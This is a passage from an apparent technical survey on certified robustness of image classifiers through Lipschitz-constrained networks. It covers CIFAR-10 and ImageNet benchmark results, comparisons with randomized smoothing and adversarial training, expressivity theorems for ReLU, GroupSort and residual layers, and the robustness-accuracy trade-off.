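| LipNeXt (2026) | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| Improved LiResNet (2023) | Yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| BRONet (2025) | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 | – | – |

From Cayley to LipNeXt, clean accuracy and CRA both rose, so the newer networks are better overall rather than trading one for the other. Progress has been weaker at the larger radius of 108/255, where the best CRA without generated data is still AOL's 49.0% from 2022, though AOL gives up some clean accuracy to reach it. As of early December 2026, no later result appears to have beaten LipNeXt at 36/255.

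These figures assume that every layer's constant is at most 1. LipNeXt approximates its rotations and trains with low-precision numbers, so Brau and colleagues note that whether its constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Even small errors could matter because they compound across layers. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by 1% too much, the constant would be 1.01³², or about 1.37, and the true guaranteed radius would be 27% smaller than the stated one.

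Rounding can invalidate a certificate even when the certifier computes exactly. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program, because the proof assumed exact arithmetic while the network ran with rounded numbers. None of this shows that the LipNeXt record is wrong, but a certificate that also covered rounding would give stronger support for it.

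### Where the accuracy goes

A low CRA can have three causes. The network may misclassify the clean image, a perturbation may change a correct prediction, or the prediction may be safe but the certificate too weak to prove it. Attacking the certified network helps separate the last two. The table shows four networks on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. The AutoAttack results for BRONet come from Lai and colleagues, and the rest come from *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025). CPL is another type of layer, from 2022. The BRONet here is smaller than the one in the previous table.

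| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | CRA | Lost to the attack | Neither broken nor certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 78.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| SLL | 73.3 | 70.3 | 64.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| BRONet | 81.1 | 76.1 | 69.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Improved LiResNet, generated data | 87.0 | 82.3 | 78.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

BRONet's largest loss is in clean accuracy, which is about 14 points below that of an ordinary network. AutoAttack then breaks another 5.0% of the images, and a further 6.2% survive the attack but are not certified. A looser-than-necessary certificate can therefore account for at most 6.2 points of the loss at this radius. The true figure may be lower, because a better attack might break some of these images.

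The share of images in doubt grows quickly with the radius. At 108/255, BRONet keeps 62.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the certificate covers only 40.4%, which leaves 22.2% of the images in doubt. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports the same pattern for networks that label every pixel of an image. One reason it gives is that the worst case assumed by the certificate becomes less feasible as the perturbation grows. In a classifier, that worst case requires the top score to fall and the rival's score to rise at the maximum rate all the way to the edge of the ball. A CRA of 40% at the larger radius is therefore much less informative about the network's actual robustness than a CRA of 70% at the smaller one.

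LipShiFT itself, a network modelled on vision transformers, seems to have a much tighter certificate, with 65.0% accuracy under attack and a CRA of 63.2%. However, Menon and colleagues multiply their estimate of its Lipschitz constant by the share of units that dropout keeps during training. Dropout is normally off at test time, so it doesn't reduce the constant then. The true constant may therefore be larger than their estimate, and the true CRA lower. In their tests, the CRA was highest at the highest dropout rate, which they attribute to this adjustment.

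Lipschitz-constrained networks lose clean accuracy mostly because they are trained to have large margins. When Prach and Lampert used a loss function that required only tiny margins, the Lipschitz bound alone lowered their 1-Lipschitz network's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The rest of the drop in networks such as BRONet comes from requiring margins large enough to certify, with present designs and data.

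### Moving along the trade-off

Lowering the temperature t has the same effect as raising the cap on L. (The τ of Béthune and colleagues is 1/t.) *LiST* reports results for versions of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a range of caps on L. The last two columns below are not directly comparable, because the attack is AutoAttack with a Euclidean size of 0.5, about three and a half times the radius used for the CRA.

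| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack of size 0.5 | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, no cap | 93.0% | 0.3% | – |
| Adversarial training, no cap | 87.0% | 61.9% | – |

Raising the Lipschitz bound L from 1 to 4 improves all three measures, so a bound that is too tight for the training loss lowers accuracy without improving robustness. Above L = 4, clean accuracy keeps rising but robustness falls.

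The CRA falls much faster than the accuracy under attack. With L = 128, a certificate at 36/255 requires a margin of √2 × 128 × 0.141, or about 26. Training with plain cross-entropy does little to push margins that high, because with two classes the loss is already below 0.0001 at a margin of 10. The network still withstands the larger attack on a third of the images. It is far more robust than the ordinary network, although its certificate proves almost none of that robustness.

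*LiST* proposes a method that chooses the cap L automatically. After each pass through the data, it uses held-out images to find the factor T by which the network's scores should be divided so that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. It then replaces L by L/T. If L is 40 and the network is so overconfident that T is 1.25, the new cap is 32. Starting values between 0.01 and 10 all led to nearly the same cap, about 35 on CIFAR-10. The resulting network had 86.6% clean accuracy and a CRA of 34.5%. Adding an offset of 3 to the loss changed these to 76.9% and 63.1%.

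So the cap that gives well-calibrated probabilities is far from the one that gives the best certificates. It also depends on the amount of data. With only 1,000 training images, the method produced a cap of about 5. A single clean-accuracy figure for "Lipschitz networks" therefore means little without the same network's CRA.

### Adversarial training and randomized smoothing

Adversarial training gives better results against known attacks. In the *LiST* table, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 beats every network with a cap of 16 or less on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Adding the offset raises accuracy under attack only to 53.0%, which does not change this. Stronger designs narrow the difference. The improved LiResNet gets 82.3% right under an attack of size 0.141, but the adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues got 82.5% at size 0.25, with higher clean accuracy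 and no generated data. Their attack may have been weaker than AutoAttack, which would somewhat inflate their network's measured accuracy under attack.

The difference is larger when the attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255. Lai and colleagues report 21.0% accuracy for BRONet under AutoAttack, while Wu and colleagues measured 54.7% for a wide network trained with TRADES. This isn't a fair test of BRONet, because its designers trained it for Euclidean distance, and such a change can have a Euclidean size of about 1.7, twelve times the benchmark radius. Every method gives up a lot of accuracy to certify at this distance. The certified networks that Lai and colleagues list at 8/255 have a CRA of about 35% and clean accuracy of around 50%.

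Randomized smoothing is a closer competitor to Lipschitz-constrained networks than adversarial training is, because it provides a certificate and adversarial training doesn't. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to certification under Euclidean distance.

Smoothing takes any classifier, runs it on many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added, and outputs the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most likely answers have probabilities p_A and p_B, then

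certified radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The strongest versions first remove the noise with a diffusion model and then classify the cleaned image, a method that *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also builds on.

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* reports a higher CRA for smoothing than for its improved LiResNet on CIFAR-10 at every radius it compares. The best smoothing method had a CRA of 79.3% at radius 0.25, 65.5% at 0.5 and 39.8% at 1.0, while the improved LiResNet had 69.5%, 52.2% and 35.1%. The smoothing methods date from 2022 or earlier. LipNeXt has since narrowed the gap but probably not closed it. Linear interpolation between its results at 36/255 (81.7%) and 72/255 (68.6%) gives about 72% at radius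 0.25.

Hu and colleagues point out that smoothing takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the network to certify one image, while a 1-Lipschitz network needs one. A smoothing certificate can also be wrong, usually with a probability below 0.1%. Most evaluations use at most 1,000 test images, so a CRA near 79% has a standard error of at least 1.3 points, which is far too small to explain a ten-point lead. Smoothing certificates also seem to be loose, since *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found that the accuracy they certify is lower than the accuracy measured under attack.

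A smoothed classifier also has a Lipschitz bound, so smoothing helps show whether such a bound has to reduce accuracy this much. Brau and colleagues explain that after the conversion with Φ⁻¹, each class's score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original classifier. The radius above follows from that constant and the margin, just as it does for a 1-Lipschitz network. So functions with a known global constant can certify about ten points more of CIFAR-10 than the improved LiResNet did. At least that part of LiResNet's shortfall came from the way people build and train 1-Lipschitz networks, or from the data they use. The data could be an important part of the explanation, since the best smoothing results rely on ready-made components that may have been trained on many more images.

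### What larger networks have changed

In 2021, the Cayley network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 20 points below an ordinary network's. For the largest LipNeXt, the gap is two or three points. Certification at 36/255 therefore doesn't require a gap as large as the earlier one, at least for a problem with ten classes.

The gap between a network's clean accuracy and its CRA has shrunk much less, from 13.2 points for the Cayley network to 11.0 for the largest LipNeXt. Most of the progress in CRA has thus come from classifying more clean images correctly, while the share of images classified correctly but not certified has stayed roughly the same.

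Network size explains only part of the progress, and it helps mainly at small radii. Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters without using generated data. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.5% to 85.0% and CRA at 36/255 rose from 71.2% to 73.2%, but CRA at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Enlarging the network further raised clean accuracy but lowered CRA. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network fits the training images with margins that don't carry over to new images.

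Generated images eased the problem. With them, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt did better than a 256-million-parameter one at every radius, gaining 4.5 points of clean accuracy, 2.5 points of CRA at 36/255 and 0.9 at 108/255. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, adding three generated images for each real one raised the improved LiResNet's CRA from 69.2% to 78.1%. The generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, but a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images then removed the least convincing fifth of its output. Some of the gain may therefore come from outside data.

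The accuracy gap is wider on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, the largest LipNeXt reaches 63.6% clean accuracy and 55.2% CRA. The classifier that filtered the generated images reaches 86% clean accuracy, although its pretraining gives it a large advantage.

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of network size more systematically on 400 ImageNet classes, at the much larger radius of 1. Making the network four times as wide, which takes about 16 times as many parameters, raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and CRA from 22.9% to 30.0%. The second doubling of width helped as much as the first, so the gains had not levelled off. Adding layers eventually stopped helping, with a CRA of 26.9% at 64 layers and 26.8% at 128.

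These trends make it hard to argue that the networks have reached a ceiling, but each further point takes a large increase in scale. On all thousand classes, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised CRA at radius 1 by 1.3 points, to 22.4%. The network trained for that radius classifies only 41.0% of clean images correctly, 16 points fewer than the one trained for 36/255. Hu and colleagues chose radius 1 because it is common in work on smoothing, but at that radius they compare LipNeXt only with another Lipschitz network, LiResNet. LiResNet had 18.8% clean accuracy and a CRA of 14.2%.

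## Is accuracy lost because these networks cannot express good classifiers?

A lack of expressive power, meaning that no choice of weights would give a good classifier, probably explains little of the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 with Euclidean perturbations, because current 1-Lipschitz designs can fit far more than their test results suggest. Smaller networks may still lack expressive power, since larger 1-Lipschitz networks are more accurate. Limited expressive power was part of the problem for early designs built from ReLU, and it still matters when an attacker may change every pixel.

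A 1-Lipschitz function can't follow a curve such as x² where the curve is steeper than 1, but classification is less demanding because only the order of the scores matters. Béthune and colleagues prove that if the inputs of two classes don't touch, some 1-Lipschitz function classifies them all correctly, however intricate the boundary. One such function is the signed distance to the boundary (positive on one side, negative on the other), which Leino and colleagues also used. Its slope is 1 almost everywhere, and it certifies the true distance to the boundary.

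Some 1-Lipschitz functions are therefore accurate classifiers. But a given network architecture can compute only some 1-Lipschitz functions, and those may not include the accurate ones.

### A simple function that ReLU networks miss

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) gives the absolute value |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, as an example. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the last layer adds the two results.

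Under the maximum-coordinate distance, a matrix's stretching factor is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. This factor is 1 for the first layer and 2 for the last, so the product bound is 2, twice the true constant. The bound is too large because it allows for both ReLUs being active at once, which never happens.

Choosing other weights doesn't help. Huster and colleagues follow a network's output along a straight line through the input space and define its variability as

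V = total change in slope + |slope at the far left| + |slope at the far right|.

A straight line of slope 1 has V = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. For |x|, the slope changes from −1 to 1, so V = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A ReLU can't increase V, and a layer can multiply V by at most its stretching factor. A network with a product bound of k therefore has V ≤ 2k, so any ReLU network that computes |x| needs a product bound of at least 2.

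The problem grows with the number of turns. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and nine turns has V = 18 + 2 = 20, so a ReLU network needs a product bound of at least 10 to compute it. Any radius calculated from that bound is at most a tenth of the radius that the true constant would certify. Forcing the bound down to 1 produces a flatter function with smaller margins.

Huster and colleagues also saw signs of this limit when they trained a two-layer network on handwritten digits with a penalty on the product bound. Strengthening the penalty at first made more predictions certifiable, but beyond some point it only reduced clean accuracy. The same happened on the training images, and extra layers helped little. They concluded that such networks suffer much more from underfitting (failing to fit even the training data) than from overfitting.

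Huster and colleagues found support for this when they calculated a tighter bound for the two layers jointly, instead of multiplying a separate bound for each. The bound for |x| fell to 1, and they could certify more digits with networks trained using the joint bound. One of these networks had learned a function that varies too much for any network whose product bound has the same value.

### Sorting instead of cutting off

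Huster and colleagues proved their limit only for the maximum-coordinate distance. Their extension to Euclidean distance relies on an inequality between matrix norms that is false in general. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, give a related result for the Euclidean case and explain it through the gradient.

The slope of a network's output with respect to its input is a product of factors, one for each layer and activation. If every factor is at most 1, the slope can reach 1 only if no factor shrinks it. A ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative, so the slope can be 1 everywhere only if every ReLU that affects the output is always active, which makes the network linear. Anil and colleagues prove this for all activations that act on one unit at a time and never decrease, provided that no weight matrix increases the Euclidean length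 of a vector. Networks with these constraints therefore can't exactly compute |x| or the signed distance to any curved boundary.

Trained networks show the same tension. Anil and colleagues trained two digit classifiers with a cap of 10 on the Lipschitz constant. The ReLU network's steepest slopes were only about 8, while the other network, which used a different activation, came closer to the cap. As they tightened the cap on ReLU networks, more units stayed active most of the time. In the worst case, about 10% were active on every image and so acted as linear units.

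The other activation was GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, GroupSort is the MaxMin activation that many current networks use. To compute |x|, a network can sort (x, −x) and keep the larger value, which gives a product bound of 1. This also works under Euclidean distance if the network scales the pair by 1/√2, sorts it, and divides the difference between the two values by √2.

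Anil and colleagues measured expressive power by training networks to give high outputs on one set of points and low outputs on another. They chose the points so that the best 1-Lipschitz function, a set of cones with slope 1, would score 1. FullSort in the table sorts a whole layer at once.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
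|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ReLU networks reached only about half of the highest possible score, and extra depth barely helped when there were many inputs. These scores depend on how easy each network is to train as well as on its expressive power.

### What the universality theorem covers

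Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on a bounded set of inputs. A single linear layer can match such a function at any two inputs. Two networks can also run side by side, with a final sort that selects the larger or smaller of their outputs. Combining enough simple functions through these maxima and minima gives an arbitrarily close approximation to the target function.

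The theorem doesn't cover the networks in the Euclidean benchmarks. Its target functions can be 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, but its hidden layers must obey the maximum-coordinate limit on row sums. The benchmark networks instead limit each matrix's Euclidean stretching factor, and the proof fails for them because stacking two matrices that each have a factor of 1 can give a matrix with a factor of √2. Anil and colleagues left this case open, although they found no 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate in practice. Brau and colleagues still say that the transfer to the Euclidean setting is "not immediate".

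A classifier with many classes also needs many outputs. Anil and colleagues cover networks with several outputs when distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, but Brau and colleagues say the general case is unknown. One could instead use a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class. The gap between two scores could then change by up to 2 per unit of distance, compared with √2 for a single 1-Lipschitz network, so the certified radii would be about 29% smaller for the same margins.

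Universality also does not limit how large the network must be. Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019), in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, prove that three layers of unlimited width are enough for universality with FullSort under the maximum-coordinate distance. Two layers seem to be too few, though they did not prove this. In their experiments, two-layer networks failed to learn a simple roof-shaped function of two inputs that a three-layer network can represent exactly.

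González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026), in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, show that a MaxMin network with about ε^(−q) parameters, up to a constant factor, can approximate a function of q inputs with bounded slopes to within an error of about ε. At that rate, halving the error takes 2^q times as many parameters, which is far too many to be practical when the inputs are the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. For smoother functions the exponent is smaller.

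This difficulty comes from the number of inputs, and the constraint on the layers adds little to it. González-Sanz and colleagues show that when constrained networks learn a smooth function from noisy examples, their error falls with the number of examples at the best rate any method can achieve, up to logarithmic factors. However, their fixed bound on the network's Lipschitz constant may be larger than the target function's own constant, and certificates could shrink by the ratio of the two.

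### When every coordinate can change at once

The maximum-coordinate distance causes a more serious problem. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, show it with datasets in which each of the d inputs is 0 or 1. One of the simplest tasks is logical OR, where the answer is "yes" if any input is 1. Two different inputs are always at distance 1, so a nearest-neighbour classifier can certify a radius of 1/2. Zhang and colleagues prove that a standard network, with limited weights and an activation that acts on one unit at a time, can't certify more than

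1/(2d)

on some dataset for this task. The same limit holds for every task in which the answer depends only on how many inputs are 1, unless the answer is always the same.

The limit for logical OR can be derived by starting with all d inputs at 0 and switching on each one in a separate trial. The absolute weights into each unit add up to at most 1, so a first-layer unit's absolute changes over the d trials also add up to at most 1. The activation can't enlarge these changes, and the weights into later units are bounded in the same way, so the final score's absolute changes add up to at most 1 too. In at least one trial, the score therefore changes by at most 1/d. The answer must change from "no" to "yes" in that trial, so the score crosses zero and is within 1/(2d) of zero either before or after the switch.

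With 3,072 inputs, such a network can certify all these points only up to a radius of 1/6,144, or about one twenty-fourth of a brightness step. The nearest-neighbour classifier certifies a radius of more than 127 steps.

An order statistic, such as the largest or the k-th largest of the inputs, is not subject to this limit. A weighted sum has to divide a total weight of 1 among the inputs in advance, but the maximum rises from 0 to 1 whichever input is switched on, and it is still 1-Lipschitz. Standard networks can't approximate the maximum well. Zhang and colleagues prove that on d inputs between 0 and 1, the networks' worst-case error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d), which for large d is hardly better than always answering 1/2.

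This result also covers activations that preserve the gradient, such as the absolute value. Losing the gradient therefore doesn't fully explain the weakness of standard networks under the maximum-coordinate distance.

GroupSort computes order statistics directly, but it needs many layers when it sorts values in groups of two, a version called MaxMin. Finding the largest of many values then takes rounds of pairwise comparisons, as in a knockout tournament. Zhang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network needs at least 13 layers to approximate the maximum of 3,072 inputs well. For some tasks with 0-or-1 inputs, the required depth grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Earlier GroupSort networks for this distance had no more than four layers because deeper ones were hard to train.

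Zhang and colleagues therefore designed SortNet, whose units take weighted sums of sorted inputs. On handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, SortNet reached a certified robust accuracy of 93.4%, while a GroupSort network certified almost nothing useful. This is good evidence that the choice of architecture can greatly reduce certified accuracy under this distance. But SortNet also used its own training method, so the result doesn't fully separate expressive power from ease of training.

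The Boolean limit doesn't apply to Euclidean distance. Under a Euclidean constraint, a layer can rotate two values a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, take the absolute value of the difference, and rotate back to get the larger and the smaller of the two. The rotation preserves Euclidean length, but the absolute values in each of its rows sum to √2, which the maximum-coordinate constraint forbids. Anil and colleagues show that MaxMin and the absolute value are equally expressive under the Euclidean constraint. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore can't explain the accuracy gap in the usual Euclidean benchmarks.

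### ReLU in residual layers

A 1-Lipschitz network can also use ReLU without losing expressive power if its layers have a different form. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual layers, which subtract a correction from their input instead of replacing it:

output = x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where W has a stretching factor of at most 1. Each such layer is 1-Lipschitz.

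One of these layers can compute the maximum and minimum of two numbers exactly, as MaxMin does. Let W be the row (−1, 1)/√2 and let b be 0. For the input (1, 4), Wx is 3/√2, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the correction is (−3, 3). Subtracting it from the input gives (4, 1). For the input (4, 1), Wx is negative, so the correction is zero and the order stays the same.

Murari and colleagues prove that networks of such layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. Brau and colleagues take this as evidence that the residual form makes designs such as CPL and SLL expressive enough. But the theorem only requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz and doesn't separately limit the first linear map. In practice, designers also limit that map's Lipschitz constant to 1, a case Murari and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover.

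They also construct a version that obeys explicit limits in every layer and needs only d + 3 units per layer for a d-dimensional input, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image. It carries a copy of the input through its layers, computes one linear piece of the target at a time, and keeps running maxima and minima. The width stays fixed, but the depth grows with the number of pieces. For networks with several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove an approximation result for the first kind of network, but the approximating networks may themselves exceed a Lipschitz constant of 1.

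### Can the networks fit the data?

Approximation theorems show what some network of a given kind could do, but training experiments are needed to see what an actual network does. In one such experiment, Béthune and colleagues fit random labels with 99.96% accuracy, so the Lipschitz constraint doesn't force a simple decision boundary. But that fit didn't require useful margins.

Another of their experiments did require steep slopes. They successfully trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a jagged, almost fractal curve. The signed distance uses the full slope of 1 almost everywhere, so the network combined a complicated boundary with the largest possible certificates. But this problem had only two input dimensions.

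Béthune and colleagues also explain why 1-Lipschitz networks can look less expressive than they are. Suppose two images from different classes are 0.5 apart. The best 1-Lipschitz score is 0.25 for one and −0.25 for the other. Both predictions are right and as robust as possible, but the usual cross-entropy loss is still 0.58, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Judged by its loss, the network would seem to have failed to fit the data.

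Prach and Lampert tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks can fit real images with large margins. They trained a convolutional and a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They set the loss to penalize small margins, switched off data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping and flipping), and went through the data 3,000 times. Both networks fitted the training images robustly. The fully connected one had almost perfect CRA on them even at a radius of 1, about seven times the benchmark radius. Both did much worse on test images at every radius.

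This contradicts Huster and colleagues' diagnosis, at least for modern networks on CIFAR-10. A network that certifies nearly all its training images at radius 1 can't be underfitting them at radius 0.141. The two experiments differ in their layers, activations, losses and length of training, so it isn't clear which change removed the underfitting. Prach and Lampert note that fitting the images robustly seems to require very long training, so some earlier networks may have looked less expressive than they were because they weren't trained for long enough.

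The 1-Lipschitz architecture that Prach and Lampert trained with two different losses can generalise about as well as an ordinary network when large margins aren't required. It reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one of the losses, even though 1-Lipschitz networks usually lack batch normalisation and max pooling (keeping only the largest value in each small region), which help ordinary networks.

### Fitting 50,000 images is not fitting the distribution

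In these experiments, a 1-Lipschitz network could certify its training images with large margins or classify new images accurately with small ones, but no setting of the weights achieved both. Training may have missed a setting that does, or the architecture may be too small to contain one. Prach and Lampert state that their networks have enough capacity for the current training set, but not necessarily for the whole distribution of images it came from.

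One of their own results suggests that the difference matters. When they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on only the 16 largest principal components of CIFAR-10, its CRA on the training images was 97% without augmentation and 64% with it. Augmentation makes the network classify many versions of each image, which is closer to fitting a distribution than to memorising a list. But it also blanks out part of each image, which removes information about the class, so the lower CRA doesn't show that the network lacks capacity.

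ImageNet is harder, with 1.28 million training images and a thousand classes. The fits by Béthune and colleagues and by Prach and Lampert provide little evidence on whether a 1-Lipschitz network of practical size could certify so many images. Zhang and colleagues trained SortNet on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, using the maximum-coordinate distance, and reached a CRA of 9.5% at best. A larger network did noticeably better than a smaller one, and they suspected that an even larger one would improve the result.

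Similarly, among the largest Euclidean networks, widening LipNeXt kept raising its CRA on 400 ImageNet classes. This would be expected if the smaller networks were underfitting, but a larger network can also do better on test images because it generalises better. CRA on the training images would help distinguish these explanations. If it were low even after long training without augmentation, either the network's capacity or the training method would be limiting it, whereas a high figure would suggest poor generalisation, as it did on CIFAR-10.

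On CIFAR-10, the value of extra capacity seems to depend on the amount of data, since enlarging LipNeXt helped at every radius only when it was trained with generated images. Prach and Lampert expected something similar, arguing that capacity isn't the current bottleneck but that larger models would help if the training set grew by a few orders of magnitude.

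## Is a smooth and accurate classifier possible, and why is it hard to learn?

A smooth and accurate classifier very probably exists for standard image benchmarks, at least at the perturbation sizes researchers usually test, but it is hard to learn from the available images. Robust learning can take far more examples than ordinary learning, and on CIFAR-10 extra training data has raised certified accuracy more than extra parameters have.

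### Are images of different classes far enough apart?

A classifier can be correct and robust at radius r around every image only if images of different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues call such data r-separated. They measured the separation of four image datasets using the maximum-coordinate distance. The table shows the smallest distance they found between two training images of different classes, and between a test image and a training image of another class.

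| Collection | Training to training | Test to training | Usual perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, even the two closest training images from different classes differ by about 54 brightness steps in at least one colour value. Perturbing each image by the usual 8 steps would close less than a third of that gap.

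If a whole distribution is r-separated, some smooth classifier is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. The proof uses distance-based scores, each with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. The same scores give every robust classifier a smooth version, but this proof groups images by their true class instead of by a classifier's predictions.

For CIFAR-10, r would be half of 0.212, or 0.106. After a perturbation of 0.031, an image is still within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from every other class, so the classifier still classifies it correctly. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/0.106, or about 9.4.

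For the Euclidean benchmark, which uses a radius of 0.141, images of different classes have to be at least 0.282 apart. A difference of 0.212 in one colour value doesn't guarantee that, but photographs differ in many pixels at once. Prach and Lampert measured how the distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to its nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows. Extrapolating from their estimates gives a typical Euclidean distance of roughly 9 for the full training set. The classes are therefore probably well separated in this distance too, though the closest pair of images from different classes could be much closer than that.

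### A distribution where accuracy and robustness conflict

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification. They contrast their result with a distribution that makes the trade-off unavoidable, which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). Each input in this distribution has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with a small chance of the wrong sign. The other features are weak, and each follows a Gaussian distribution whose mean is slightly positive for one class and slightly negative for the other.

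Suppose the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, and there are 1,000 weak features with means of ±0.1 and variance 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate and withstands any change smaller than 1 in each coordinate. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum of the weak features is more accurate on clean data. For the positive class, the sum averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 32, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can move all the weak means from 0.1 to −0.1, which gives the weak features the same distribution as those of the other class.

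No classifier can avoid this. After the attack, positive inputs differ from ordinary negative ones only in the strong feature, which is +1 for 95% of the attacked positives and 5% of the ordinary negatives. Any kind of input is therefore at most 19 times as common among attacked positives as among ordinary negatives, so a classifier that labels 1% of ordinary negatives as positive can recognise at most 19% of attacked positives. If its clean error rate is the same for both classes, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

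Unlike the classes in the theorem on separated data, these classes overlap. The strong feature is sometimes wrong and a Gaussian feature can take any value, so inputs of different classes can be arbitrarily close together. The attacker must also be able to change each feature by the full distance between the two class means of a weak feature. Yang and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for images, where the usual perturbations are several times smaller than the measured distances between classes.

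Their measurements can't rule out a distribution in which accuracy and robustness conflict, however. Suppose we drew 50,000 inputs from the example above, where they provably do. Two inputs differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so they practically always differ by more than 2 in at least one of 1,000 features. The sample would therefore look very well separated compared with an attack of size 0.2. A distance-based classifier could classify all 50,000 inputs correctly and still fail on new ones.

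Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about the whole distribution, while they measured only the available images. They expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the existing test sets, because images close to another class are too rare to appear there. That is reasonable for those test sets, but the example shows that accuracy and robustness can still conflict in the population when close pairs are rare in a sample.

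Human vision is better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Prach and Lampert point out that people are usually accurate on these tasks and that small perturbations don't change their answers. Every robust classifier has a smooth counterpart that gives the same answers near the data, so a smooth and accurate classifier should also exist. This argument applies only to perturbations that don't change people's answers, but nearly all perturbations at the benchmark radius meet that condition.

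### How many parameters does a smooth fit take?

A classifier may exist and still be too complicated for a network of practical size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a limit of this kind, now known as the law of robustness. Suppose a model with p adjustable parameters is trained on n examples, each with d input numbers. If the model fits the labels more closely than their random noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least of order

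√(nd/p).

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how much of the noise the model has fitted. Without the smoothness requirement, about n parameters are typically enough to fit n examples, but keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded takes about nd parameters.

The law has several conditions. The labels must contain noise, since otherwise the model might include a smooth function that fits everything perfectly. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and small changes to them must have limited effects on the output. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of a random input rarely strays far from its average. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of a deviation of at least t is at most

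2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²)),

where c is a constant. High-dimensional Gaussian data satisfy this condition, as do points spread evenly over a sphere, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.

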